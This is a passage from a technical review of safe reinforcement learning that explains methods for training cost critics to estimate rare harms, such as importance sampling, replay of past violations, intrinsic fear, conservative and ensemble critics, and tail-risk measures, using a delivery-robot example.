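Some failures need several unlucky events in a row, and a proposal that only chooses starting conditions cannot produce that sequence. Corso and colleagues' proposals instead choose each push based on the pendulum's current state. Because the program may have few or no failures to learn from at first, it initially treats the most dangerous episodes as failures, even if the pendulum stayed up, and gradually tightens the definition. This requires a measure of how close each episode came to failure. Uesato and colleagues had only a yes-or-no signal, so they did not expect this kind of adaptive method to work in their tests.

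With 50,000 simulated episodes, the best version's average error was about 10 per cent, compared with around 100 per cent for a plain frequency estimate. Both of Corso and colleagues' algorithms failed in early experiments when each disturbance had many dimensions, as it would if the operator altered every pixel of a camera image.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents Accelerated Policy Evaluation, a method that learns the critic and the proposal together. It treats the environment as an adversary whose normal behaviour is known. After each step, the method updates the estimated probability of failure with a weighted temporal-difference target. It then uses the new estimates in the ideal rule for disturbances, which makes moves toward danger more common and provides more failures for improving the estimates.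 Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates and the proposal both converge to the right answer when the values are stored in a table. In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.004, the method needed 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for a plain frequency.

In a harder test, a car turned left across the path of another vehicle, and the true crash rate was 1.7 in a million. The method started with an unusually wide range of behaviour by the other vehicle so that some crashes would happen early. By the end, three-quarters of the simulated episodes produced a crash, and the estimate of the crash rate had settled within about 1,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 1.76 million episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

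Accelerated Policy Evaluation's estimate was still rough, averaging about 2.8 crashes in a million over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A rival adaptive method produced crashes even more often but estimated a rate close to zero, perhaps because it concentrated on only some types of crash. Its estimate was less useful but had a lower root mean squared error, 1.7 in a million against 3.1 for Accelerated Policy Evaluation. The critic that always predicts zero likewise scored better on a common measure of error despite being less useful.

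*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) later applied such searches to a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test scenario, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two learned methods found failures where random testing had found none. The methods are therefore useful for finding faults, but measuring a failure rate would also require realistic probabilities for the noise and good coverage of the different failures.

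### Training a critic on the altered data

Most of these methods estimate one overall failure rate, but a critic needs an estimate for every state and action. In the robot example, importance sampling would improve both kinds of estimate. The altered simulator produces about 25,000 crossings of wet patches and 5,000 falls. If these divide evenly among the 50 combinations of speed and floor surface, each combination has about 100 falls, and the estimate for it has a relative error of about 9 per cent. In the ordinary log, most combinations had no falls.

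However, the best proposal for estimating an overall rate is not generally the best one for training a critic. It concentrates on the most likely routes to failure and provides little data on safe states, which the critic must also recognise. To demonstrate this trade-off, He and colleagues used a simple classification task with one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. With the same number of training examples, covering all ten regions instead of one raised accuracy in the other nine from 45 to 77 per cent. But it left less variety among the ordinary examples, and accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92 to 71 per cent.

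Weights also don't stop a network from averaging over states that it cannot tell apart. If the weights restore the natural mix of states, the network that treats all crossings of a wet patch alike still predicts a fall with probability 0.001 after a slip, when the true probability is 0.02. Importance sampling makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't change the average itself. If the operator weights only the targets, half of the crossings in the training data still involve a slip, and the prediction rises to 0.01. That is closer to the true risk after a slip, but ten times the average risk of a crossing.

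Weighting only the targets also leaves a mismatch between the training states and those the policy normally visits, which is one part of the deadly triad. Frank and colleagues' version for function approximation corrects this mismatch with a running product of weights, which can make the variance large again. They could drop the product by using entirely separate features for normal and rare-event states, but a network that takes camera images as input has no such separation.

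There is little evidence about how accurate the resulting critics are from state to state, because most of the experiments check only the estimate at the start of an episode against the true value. In Corso and colleagues' tests, the algorithm that used a learned critic was less accurate than the one that learned directly from complete episodes. Adding a network that predicted each state's failure probability made the complete-episode algorithm's results worse, possibly because the probabilities were too small for the network to represent well. The risk model built by He and colleagues guides data collection successfully, but they treat its output as a ranking because they changed the balance of safe and dangerous examples in its training data.

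Weights for random events in the environment remain valid while the policy is learning, because they don't depend on how the agent acts. But the dangerous conditions can change as the policy does, so the proposal needs regular updates. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method of Frank and colleagues to an agent that learns where to place backup computing services in case a server fails. They proved that the version that stores values in a table converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. Like the original method, *FIRE* requires a training simulator and failures that don't depend on the agent's actions.

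## Storing and replaying past violations

Importance sampling requires a simulator whose event probabilities can be adjusted. An operator who has only recorded experience can still change how often the critic trains on each part of it. This becomes more important as training succeeds, because the policy causes harm less often and so produces fewer new examples for the critic to learn from.

### How a critic forgets

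Suppose each of the delivery robot's trips takes 200 steps and the replay buffer keeps the latest million transitions. The buffer then covers 5,000 trips, which contain half a fall on average, and there is a 61 per cent chance that it contains no falls. If training makes the robot ten times safer, that chance rises to 95 per cent. In the standard set-up for Atari games, the program draws each transition about eight times before newer ones replace it, so a critic trained this way would be trained on each fall only about eight times.

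A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so a long run of uneventful trips can overwrite what it learned from a fall. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A table with a separate entry for each state would keep its entry for a loss of grip, because updates to other states don't change it. Keeping every transition forever only slows the forgetting in a network, since violations become a smaller and smaller share of the training data.

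*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) is an early account of what happens once violations have left the replay buffer. The policy can drift back toward the danger, and the network relearns to avoid it only after a new violation. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the violation.

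A small game demonstrates this. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. To do well, the player only needs to turn back at some safe height. A deep Q-network learned to do this quickly, but then switched to always moving uphill, and the player kept falling off for as long as training continued.

### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues proposed is a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps. It is in effect a cost critic with a short horizon. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last $k$ states into a danger buffer that it never empties, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. Earlier states go into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, and the program subtracts its output $F$, multiplied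 by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the target for the reward critic:

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

On the hill, with $k=5$, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Balancing a pole on a cart required earlier warning. With a short horizon, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model signalled danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late for the agent to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set $k$ to 20 for this task.

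The experiments also included three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three. It reduced the number of lost lives in *Asteroids*, but not in *Seaquest*, where the agent may have accepted the losses in exchange for more points.

Part of the benefit came from the labels, which mark the states before a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself. When Lipton and colleagues instead replayed catastrophic states more often while training an ordinary deep Q-network, its performance did not improve. This result is evidence against the idea that extra replay is enough, though they mention the test only briefly and give no figures.

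The penalty could also make an agent too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the fear model lowers average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. The hill experiment used $\lambda=40$, so a bound of 0.01 would require the best policy to spend no more than one step in 4,000 in danger. The bound is more useful when a good policy can avoid the danger, and weaker for the delivery robot, which cannot avoid wet patches.

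### Replaying the most surprising transitions

Lipton and colleagues needed someone to say which states were catastrophes. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, let the critic's own errors decide what to replay. The temporal-difference error $\delta_i$ of a stored transition is the gap between the critic's estimate and its target. The program gives each transition a priority $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every priority above zero, and draws it with probability

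$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha=0$, every transition is equally likely to be replayed, and higher values of $\alpha$ make replay more likely for transitions with large errors. New transitions enter with the highest priority in the buffer, so the program soon replays each of them at least once.

Drawing some transitions more often changes the average that the critic learns. To correct for this, the program multiplies each update by a weight:

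$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored transitions. With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary importance weight. Schaul and colleagues started with $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, arguing that a small bias matters little while the policy is still changing. They also divided the weights by the largest one, so that no weight could enlarge an update.

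The simplest test in "Prioritized Experience Replay" resembles the problem of rare harm. An agent had to choose correctly up to 16 times in a row to earn a reward, and the buffer held every possible sequence of choices. With 16 steps, only one of the 131,070 stored transitions carried a reward. Prioritized replay needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay. On 57 Atari games, it roughly doubled the speed of learning and raised the median score from 111 to 128 per cent of a human player's.

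### When surprise is a poor guide

The program recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Suppose the robot is already tipping over and the critic predicts a fall with probability 0.97. When the robot falls, the error is only 0.03, so the fall gets a low priority, much like an uneventful step. If later training lowers the critic's prediction toward 0, the real error grows toward 1, but the stored priority stays at 0.03. The transition may then go so long without replay that newer data replace it in the buffer. Schaul and colleagues suggest raising the priority of transitions that have not been replayed for a long time.

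Chance events cause the opposite error. If a faulty bumper sensor records a cost of 0.5 on half of all steps in one corridor, even a perfect critic is wrong by 0.25 every time. With $\alpha=0.6$, each of those steps has more than 40 per cent of the priority of an unexpected fall, and there may be thousands of such steps.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested replay prioritized by prediction error in a task with five options that had the same average reward, though some gave it steadily and others erratically. The program replayed the erratic options most, and its estimates were less accurate than with priorities that allowed for noise. In a grid world with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, error-based replay concentrated on the random part.

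Their alternative trains an ensemble of critics and separates two kinds of uncertainty. $E$ is the part that more learning could remove, which they estimate from the critics' disagreement and their distance from the target. $A$ is the part due to chance. The priority is

$$p_i=\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

On the Atari games, this method gave a higher median score than error-based priorities with the same ensemble. It suits rare harms less well, because chance mostly determines whether the robot falls after losing its grip. Once the critics all predict a fall with probability 0.02, the transitions where it loses its grip lose their priority. The rest of the replay algorithm is unchanged, so priorities still go out of date, and the critics could later forget what they learned from these transitions.

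### Separate stores and joint priorities

A fixed quota of unsafe examples in each batch avoids both problems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid falling for a set number of steps. They stored safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and drew 20 per cent of every batch from the safe buffer and 80 per cent from the unsafe one, however rare falls became.

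When random pushes disturbed the robot on flat ground, the critic labelled 8 per cent of unsafe episodes safe, compared with 17 per cent for an earlier fall predictor. It also raised false alarms in 7 per cent of safe episodes, compared with 2 per cent for the earlier predictor. The two predictors differed in several other ways, including how they labelled the states before a fall, and Ju and colleagues did not test the separate buffers on their own.

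A permanent store of violations can also make a critic's estimates inaccurate, because a cost value depends on the policy being followed. Suppose an early version of the robot braked hard whenever it slipped, and often fell. The stored transition "slipping, brake hard, fall" remains accurate after the robot learns to steer gently instead, but a label recording that a fall followed the slipping state within a few steps describes what happened under the old policy. The fear model and Ju's critic learn from labels of this second kind. Srinivasan and colleagues got better estimates from a small store of recent episodes, and MICE keeps only the previous round's unsafe states. Both approaches keep the data current but allow some forgetting.

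Prioritized replay needs a further change when the agent has both a reward critic and a cost critic, because one transition then has two errors. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, faced this problem with a simulated car whose cost was near zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. The cost combined the probability of a collision with the likely injury to everyone involved, so it could register a near miss as well as a crash. Their priority adds the two errors:

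$$p_i=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_{r,i}|+\frac{1}{1+\rho}\,|\delta_{c,i}|$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the reward error divided by the cost error, limited to the range 0.2 to 5. The larger error gets the larger weight, but the smaller one always gets at least a sixth of the total. A surprising reward counts as much as an equally surprising cost.

Li and Okhrin trained the car on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. They compared versions with and without prioritized replay under three cost limits and two definitions of cost, one covering all road users and the other only the car's occupants. Prioritized replay lowered the average risk to others in five of the six comparisons and raised it from 0.128 to 0.157 in the other. In the best case, with the strictest limit and a cost that covered everyone, the risk fell from 0.165 to 0.071. The standard deviations were often nearly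 as large as the averages. These results measure how the car drove, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of its cost critic.

### What the correcting weights take away

Suppose that 1 stored example in 10,000 is a violation and each batch contains 256 examples. With uniform replay, a violation appears about once every 39 batches. If violations make up half of every batch, fully correcting for this oversampling gives each one a weight of 0.0002. The 128 violations in a batch then have a total weight of 0.0256, equivalent to one violation at full weight about every 39 batches. The updates vary less from batch to batch, but their average is the same.

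The altered simulator produced about 5,000 new falls, but a replay buffer only resamples the five it has stored, so the relative error stays at 45 per cent.

*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) presents a method that looks for unusual transitions without using the critic. The method picks the recorded quantity with the most extreme outliers and scores each transition by its squared distance from the average. Saxena and Scheinker found that training with full correction weights only matched uniform sampling, so they dropped the weights. They give no separate scores for the corrected version.

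Their first test was a grid world with a large main room, a corridor and a side room. The agent had to learn to get from the corridor and side room to a goal in the main room, but only 5 per cent of the 40,000 recorded moves came from those two places. The "rare events" were seldom-visited places, not harms, but because the exact values were known, they could measure errors in both the main room and the rarely visited areas.

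| Replay rule | Success from the rare area | Value error, rare area | Value error, main room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88% | 3.33 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized by error | 89% | 2.71 | 0.26 |
| Three-quarters of draws from the most unusual tenth | 99% | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| Half from each area, using labels | 99% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Replaying unusual transitions without correction halved the error in the rare area but nearly tripled it in the main room. The method also depends on the rare cases looking different. If they lie five standard deviations from the rest and half of each batch favours unusual transitions, their share of the batch is at most about 13.5 times their natural share, however rare they are. In a second test, a robot arm sometimes had to push an object around an obstacle, and these cases could be recognised only from how the object, the goal and the obstacle were arranged. Scoring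 single transitions led to a success rate about the same as uniform replay's or worse. Scoring short stretches of movement relative to the goal raised the success rate from 49 to 69 per cent.

Other evidence suggests that prioritized replay can keep some of its benefit when corrected. On a few Atari games, Schaul and colleagues found that fully corrected prioritized replay did better on average than uniform replay, though it learned more slowly at first than the uncorrected version. One reason may be that many small steps suit a neural network better than a few large ones. Li and Okhrin also used correction weights, increasing the correction as training went on.

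The harm from leaving out the weights depends on what the program selects. Saxena and Scheinker score the state and ignore the reward. For the delivery robot, this would mean replaying all 250 losses of grip more often, whether or not a fall followed. The share that end in a fall would still be 5 in 250, so a table would still give the chance of a fall as 0.02. A network that can't represent every state well would become more accurate after a loss of grip and less accurate in other states.

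Choosing which slips to replay by their outcome biases the estimated risk of a fall. If the program replays each of the five falls 49 times as often as each of the 245 recoveries, half of the replayed slips end in a fall and the estimate rises to 0.5. Prioritized replay biases the estimate less. When the critic's estimate is exactly 0.02, a fall has an error of 0.98 and a recovery an error of 0.02, so with $\alpha=0.6$ the program replays each fall about ten times as often. Without weights to correct for this, the estimate rises until the upward updates from falls balance the downward updates from recoveries, at about 0.08, or four times the true risk.

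### Turning the output back into a probability

A classifier trained on a rebalanced mix has a similar bias, but sometimes a simple formula can remove it. Let $b$ be the natural share of violations, $m$ their share in the training batches, and $\hat p$ the classifier's output. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation are the odds before seeing the state, multiplied by a factor that measures how much more typical the state is of violations than of safe cases. Rebalancing changes only the first part. The true probability $p$ therefore satisfies

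$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\times\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-m}{m}$$

If violations make up 1 in 10,000 cases but half of each training batch, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix. Multiplying by 0.0001/0.9999 gives true odds, and a true probability, of about 0.0009. An output of 0.5 corresponds to the base rate of 0.0001. True probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1 correspond to outputs between 0.990 and 0.9991. In that range, a small error in the output greatly changes the corrected risk.

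The correction never changes which of two outputs is higher, so a system that picks the safest available action doesn't need it, but a filter that compares each output with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 1,000, does.

The formula requires the program to draw at random within each group, so that the replayed violations are typical of those the current policy would cause. Prioritising violations by error breaks this condition, and so does replaying old violations from a clumsier policy. The output must also be an accurate probability for the training mix. Ju's critic only approximates this, because its training gives less weight to falls that are further away and adds terms that smooth its predictions over time. The operator also has to know $b$. If the estimate of $b$ comes from five falls, its relative error of 45 per cent carries over to every corrected probability.

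The formula also fails for a critic trained by temporal-difference learning. In the example where the program replayed falls 49 times as often as recoveries, dividing the odds by 49 correctly reduces the estimated risk after a loss of grip from 0.5 to 0.02. But training has already used the inflated 0.5 to estimate the risk at the wet patch, giving 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 instead of 0.001. Dividing those odds by 49 gives about 0.0005, half the true risk. Such a critic therefore needs the weights during training, before inflated values affect the estimates for earlier steps.

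### Violations that are not in the buffer

If five falls make up half of every batch of 256, each of them appears more than 2.5 million times in 100,000 updates. The network can learn the incidental details of those five trips, such as the corridor or the time of day, instead of what made them dangerous. Schaul and colleagues warn that replaying only the transitions with the largest errors can cause this kind of overfitting, which is one reason their method selects transitions partly at random.

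Replay also adds no information about kinds of accident that are missing from the buffer. A critic trained only on falls on wet patches will predict falls on polished floors only if the network happens to treat the two floors alike. Even a long record can have such gaps, as Uesato and colleagues found when they reran a humanoid from its recorded failures.

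## Deliberate overestimation of cost

A designer can make the critic overestimate cost even when the replay buffer contains no accidents. The terms "conservative" and "pessimistic" cover several such methods, which address different problems. Some methods raise the estimated cost of actions that the data barely cover. Others add a margin that grows with the critic's uncertainty. Methods based on the tail of the outcome distribution estimate the cost of a bad episode instead of the average cost.

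The operator of the delivery robot might want any of these, because the robot may be about to try a manoeuvre it has rarely made, its risk estimate may rest on only five falls, or a few of its falls may injure someone while the rest only dent a parcel.

### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for rewards. It lowers the estimated reward of actions outside the training data, so that the agent doesn't chase rewards that exist only in the critic's errors. For a cost critic they reversed the sign. Their critic minimises

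$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual temporal-difference target. The squared term is ordinary training error. Inside the large brackets, the first average pushes down the estimates for recorded actions, and the second pushes up the estimates for the actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

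In a table with one entry for each state and action, the best estimate has a simple form. If $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the buffer's records of state $s$, it is

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

A policy that still behaves as it did when the data were collected gets no adjustment. Once the policy has changed, the average adjustment over the actions it chooses is positive, so the critic overestimates the policy's overall cost. The adjustment for a single action can be positive or negative.

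Suppose the robot creeps across wet patches 10 per cent of the time in the buffer and drives across at normal speed otherwise, while the current policy creeps 20 per cent of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, the estimate for creeping goes up by 0.5 and the estimate for driving goes down by about 0.06. The true values are 0.0005 for creeping and 0.001 for driving. The critic's estimate would therefore be far higher for the safer action, because the size of the adjustment depends on how much the policy has changed, not on the size of the risk. Real networks may not get near this solution. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so its value apparently mattered little in their tasks.

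The critic also filters the agent's actions during data collection, and the filter's threshold $\epsilon$ changes from one round of training to the next:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, a round without failures gives a threshold of 0.0003. If more than 3 per cent of the episodes failed, the threshold is negative, so no probability can fall below it and the agent uses the lowest of its 100 estimates. For a limit of one fall in 10,000 trips, the threshold could never exceed one in a million. Even a perfect critic would estimate a higher probability of failure than that at the depot, so the filter would always use the lowest estimate.

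The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. One of those methods, an ensemble of 20 critics without the conservative term, also brought failures close to zero but took longer.

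Even with $\chi=0$, the agents failed quite often early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's approximation error at that stage. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In another test, they put 1,000 hand-labelled safe and unsafe examples into the buffer before training, and failures dropped further.

### How much the failure bound guarantees

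Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the new policy's probability of failure after each update. With high probability,

$$V_C^{\text{new}}\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+B,\qquad\text{where}\quad B=\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ is the gap between the old policy's measured and true failure rates. An action's cost advantage is how much more cost it brings than the policy's usual behavior in that state, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of this advantage for the new policy's actions. The last term, $B$, accounts for the new policy reaching states that the old one rarely visited. It depends on $\delta$, which limits how much one update may change the policy's action probabilities, and on $\epsilon_C$, the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state.

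In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\delta$ was 0.01. The last term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon_C\approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$$

Since no probability exceeds 1, this term makes the bound uninformative unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007 or the overestimate offsets the term. If an update raised the robot's risk by 0.0005 in a single state, the term would be 0.7. The term stays below 1 in 10,000 only if no state has an expected advantage above 0.00000007.

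Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, because it depends on the policy that the update produces. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore fall back on the only value that is certain, $\epsilon_C\le 2$, and work out how much overestimation would cancel the last term. Ignoring sampling error, the condition is

$$\Delta>\frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\approx 28$$

But the critic's estimates are capped at 1. A difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 lies between −1 and 1, so $\Delta$ cannot exceed 2. With the experiments' settings, no amount of conservatism satisfies the condition. Much smaller policy updates would satisfy it, but even with $\Delta$ at its maximum, $\delta$ would have to shrink by a factor of almost 200, and a critic that far off would be useless for choosing actions. According to the paper's appendix, extreme overestimation would also leave no action below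 the threshold and stop the agent altogether, which is why the agent makes at most 100 draws. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but the evidence that the method reduces failures comes from the experiments, none of which involved a harm as rare as the robot's fall.

### Generating dangerous and unfamiliar examples

An agent that learns only from a fixed log can't test an action to find out whether the critic is wrong. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) handles this case by generating examples for which the critic should predict a high cost.

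The method first labels each recorded step with the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a step counts as unsafe if a violation with a cost of 1 follows within 13 steps. A classifier learns to recognise unsafe steps. A second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns to generate new states and actions that resemble the log and match a requested level of danger. The generated examples that the classifier marks as unsafe form one set. To get unfamiliar examples, the method uses danger levels outside the range of the log and keeps the results that the autoencoder reproduces badly, a sign that they differ from its training data.

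The critic then trains on the log as usual, except that its average estimate over the generated examples must reach a chosen minimum. A multiplier raises those estimates until the average reaches that minimum. Tao and colleagues report competitive results on a standard set of offline tasks, with the clearest gains in safety.

This extends the warning from a few recorded violations to similar situations. The method assumes, as Tao and colleagues state, that similar actions in similar states lead to a similar number of violations. That may not hold for the delivery robot, because a slipping wheel and a gripping one may differ by a single sensor reading. The log's five falls would supply about 65 unsafe steps from five places, and examples generated from them would mostly resemble those places. The unfamiliar set covers more situations, but its estimates come from a minimum the designer chose,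 without evidence of how dangerous those situations are.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues leave the critics' training alone and add caution when the policy uses their estimates. They had found SAC-Lag's estimates well below the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. Their own algorithm, CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), trains $E$ cost critics and uses

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}\big(\hat Q_C^1,\dots,\hat Q_C^E\big)+k\cdot\text{standard deviation}\big(\hat Q_C^1,\dots,\hat Q_C^E\big)$$

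UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The ensemble had four critics for tasks where robots run and six for navigation tasks. $k$ was 0.5 in all but one task. Each critic learns from its own next-state estimate without the margin, so the margin doesn't build up from step to step.

In the example with ten equally risky reactions to a loss of grip, the true cost value was 0.02, and the lowest of one critic's ten estimates, with independent errors of 0.01, averaged 0.005. With four critics whose errors are independent and $k=0.5$, the lowest of the ten combined estimates averages about 0.016, which is closer to the true value. Averaging the critics removes much of the noise, and the margin offsets part of the remaining underestimate.

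A margin that is too large reduces reward without improving safety. CAL therefore adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the limit. This keeps the policy from swinging as widely between exceeding the limit and retreating too far below it. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same states, which gives the critics more data there, so their estimates differ less and the margin shrinks.

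On navigation tasks and speed-limited running tasks, CAL had fewer violations during training than three other off-policy algorithms. It earned about as much reward as the best algorithms that learn only from fresh data, with far fewer samples. Without the margin ($k=0$), violations rose significantly, and in two navigation tasks the policy never settled within its limit. CAL updated its networks 20 times per step in most tasks, more often than the competing algorithms. When Wu and colleagues gave the competing algorithms extra updates too, those algorithms earned more reward but were no safer.

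CAL also set bids on a real advertising platform, where a violation meant missing an advertiser's target return. By the fourth week its violation rate was 17 per cent, compared with 20 to 23 per cent for the other algorithms. This improvement is useful, but the harm happens in about one case out of six, which makes the problem very different from the robot's.

The estimates with the margin were above the true cost from early in training in a hopping task, but not in a navigation task called PointButton2. Wu and colleagues explain that costs in PointButton2 were sparse, which made the values harder to learn. This result is relevant to rare harms, which also produce sparse costs.

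### Critics that agree and are wrong

The critics in CAL have the same structure, train on the same data, and differ only in their random initial weights. Their disagreement therefore measures how much the estimate depends on those weights, which is only part of the operator's uncertainty.

Four frequency tables built from the robot's log would all contain the same five falls and give the same estimate at the depot, 1 in 10,000. Their standard deviation would be zero, although the estimate has a relative error of 45 per cent. In the example with ten reactions, if the noise comes from the shared log, all four critics have the same errors. Averaging them changes nothing, the margin is zero, and the lowest estimate is again 0.005.

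Giving each critic its own random resample of the trips would fix part of this. The number of falls would vary between resamples by about 45 per cent, which is the right amount. But if the log contains no falls, neither will any resample, and every critic will predict zero. A margin based on the number of trips works better in this case. After 10,000 trips without a fall, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the chance of a fall.

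Neural networks with different starting weights can extrapolate differently where they have no data, so disagreement within an ensemble can indicate that a state looks new. It does not identify a familiar state where harm is possible but has not yet occurred. If the robot's battery can catch fire in an ordinary corridor, the log may contain thousands of visits to that corridor, all with a cost of zero. The critics will all predict a cost near zero there, and their predictions will be closer together than almost anywhere else.

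Longer training makes this worse. In CAL, the standard deviation of the critics' cost estimates decays toward zero as the policy settles. Wu and colleagues present this as a strength because the estimates also approach the measured costs. That is reasonable for frequent costs, but for a rare harm the critics' estimates can converge long before the data contain the first violation.

### The bad tail of outcomes

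The average cost may not be enough even for an operator who knows every probability exactly. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall on every trip, at a cost of 1, and another does no damage except on one trip in 10,000, when the cost is 10,000. Both have an average cost of 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\omega$ of outcomes, distinguishes them. For the worst 1 per cent of trips, it is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

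A distributional critic can estimate CVaR because it learns the probability distribution of the total future cost, not just the average. An early example, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), uses a formula to calculate CVaR from such a critic and takes as an input the risk tolerance, which users can adjust after training. In 2021, Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which uses a distributional critic to keep the CVaR of the cost below a limit. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), WCSAC and a similar method had fewer violations than methods that limit the average cost. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version of WCSAC for several agents.

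CVaR is much less useful when the only cost is a single failure with a cost of 1. If the failure has probability $p$ and $p$ is smaller than $\omega$, the worst fraction contains every failure and some safe episodes, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\omega=\frac{p}{\omega}$$

Here, the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent is the ordinary cost value multiplied by 10. Limiting it to 0.001 is the same as limiting the probability of a fall, $p$, to 0.0001, and a 45 per cent error in $p$ produces a 45 per cent error in the CVaR.

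The shape that the critic assumes for the distribution matters too. WCSAC learns a mean and a variance and treats the total cost as normally distributed. For the delivery robot the mean is 0.0001 and the standard deviation about 0.01, and the normal curve gives very different results from the true distribution:

| Worst fraction of trips | True CVaR | CVaR from a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.018 |
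| 1% | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.040 |

The normal curve overestimates the robot's risk by a factor of 18 at the top of the table and underestimates it by a factor of 25 at the bottom. Wu and colleagues found that learning the variance by temporal differences was also less stable in practice than taking it from an ensemble, which may be one reason CAL did better than WCSAC.

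A distributional critic models randomness in the outcomes, while an ensemble estimates ignorance about them, which more data would reduce. A method that handles one can fail completely at the other. For example, a distributional critic trained on a log without falls will learn that the cost is always zero, so the average of its worst predicted outcomes will also be zero, whatever fraction of outcomes is averaged. To be cautious about both, a designer would need an ensemble of distributional critics, and even those could all miss the same harm.

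### Extrapolating from the largest costs

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used for floods and financial crashes, offers a better-founded shape for the tail. For a broad class of distributions, the amount by which independent observations exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(\text{excess}\le x)=1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

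The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape $\xi$ sets how quickly large values become rare. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, and a negative $\xi$ means there is a largest possible value. An operator can fit these two numbers to moderately large costs to estimate the probability of costs larger than any in the log.

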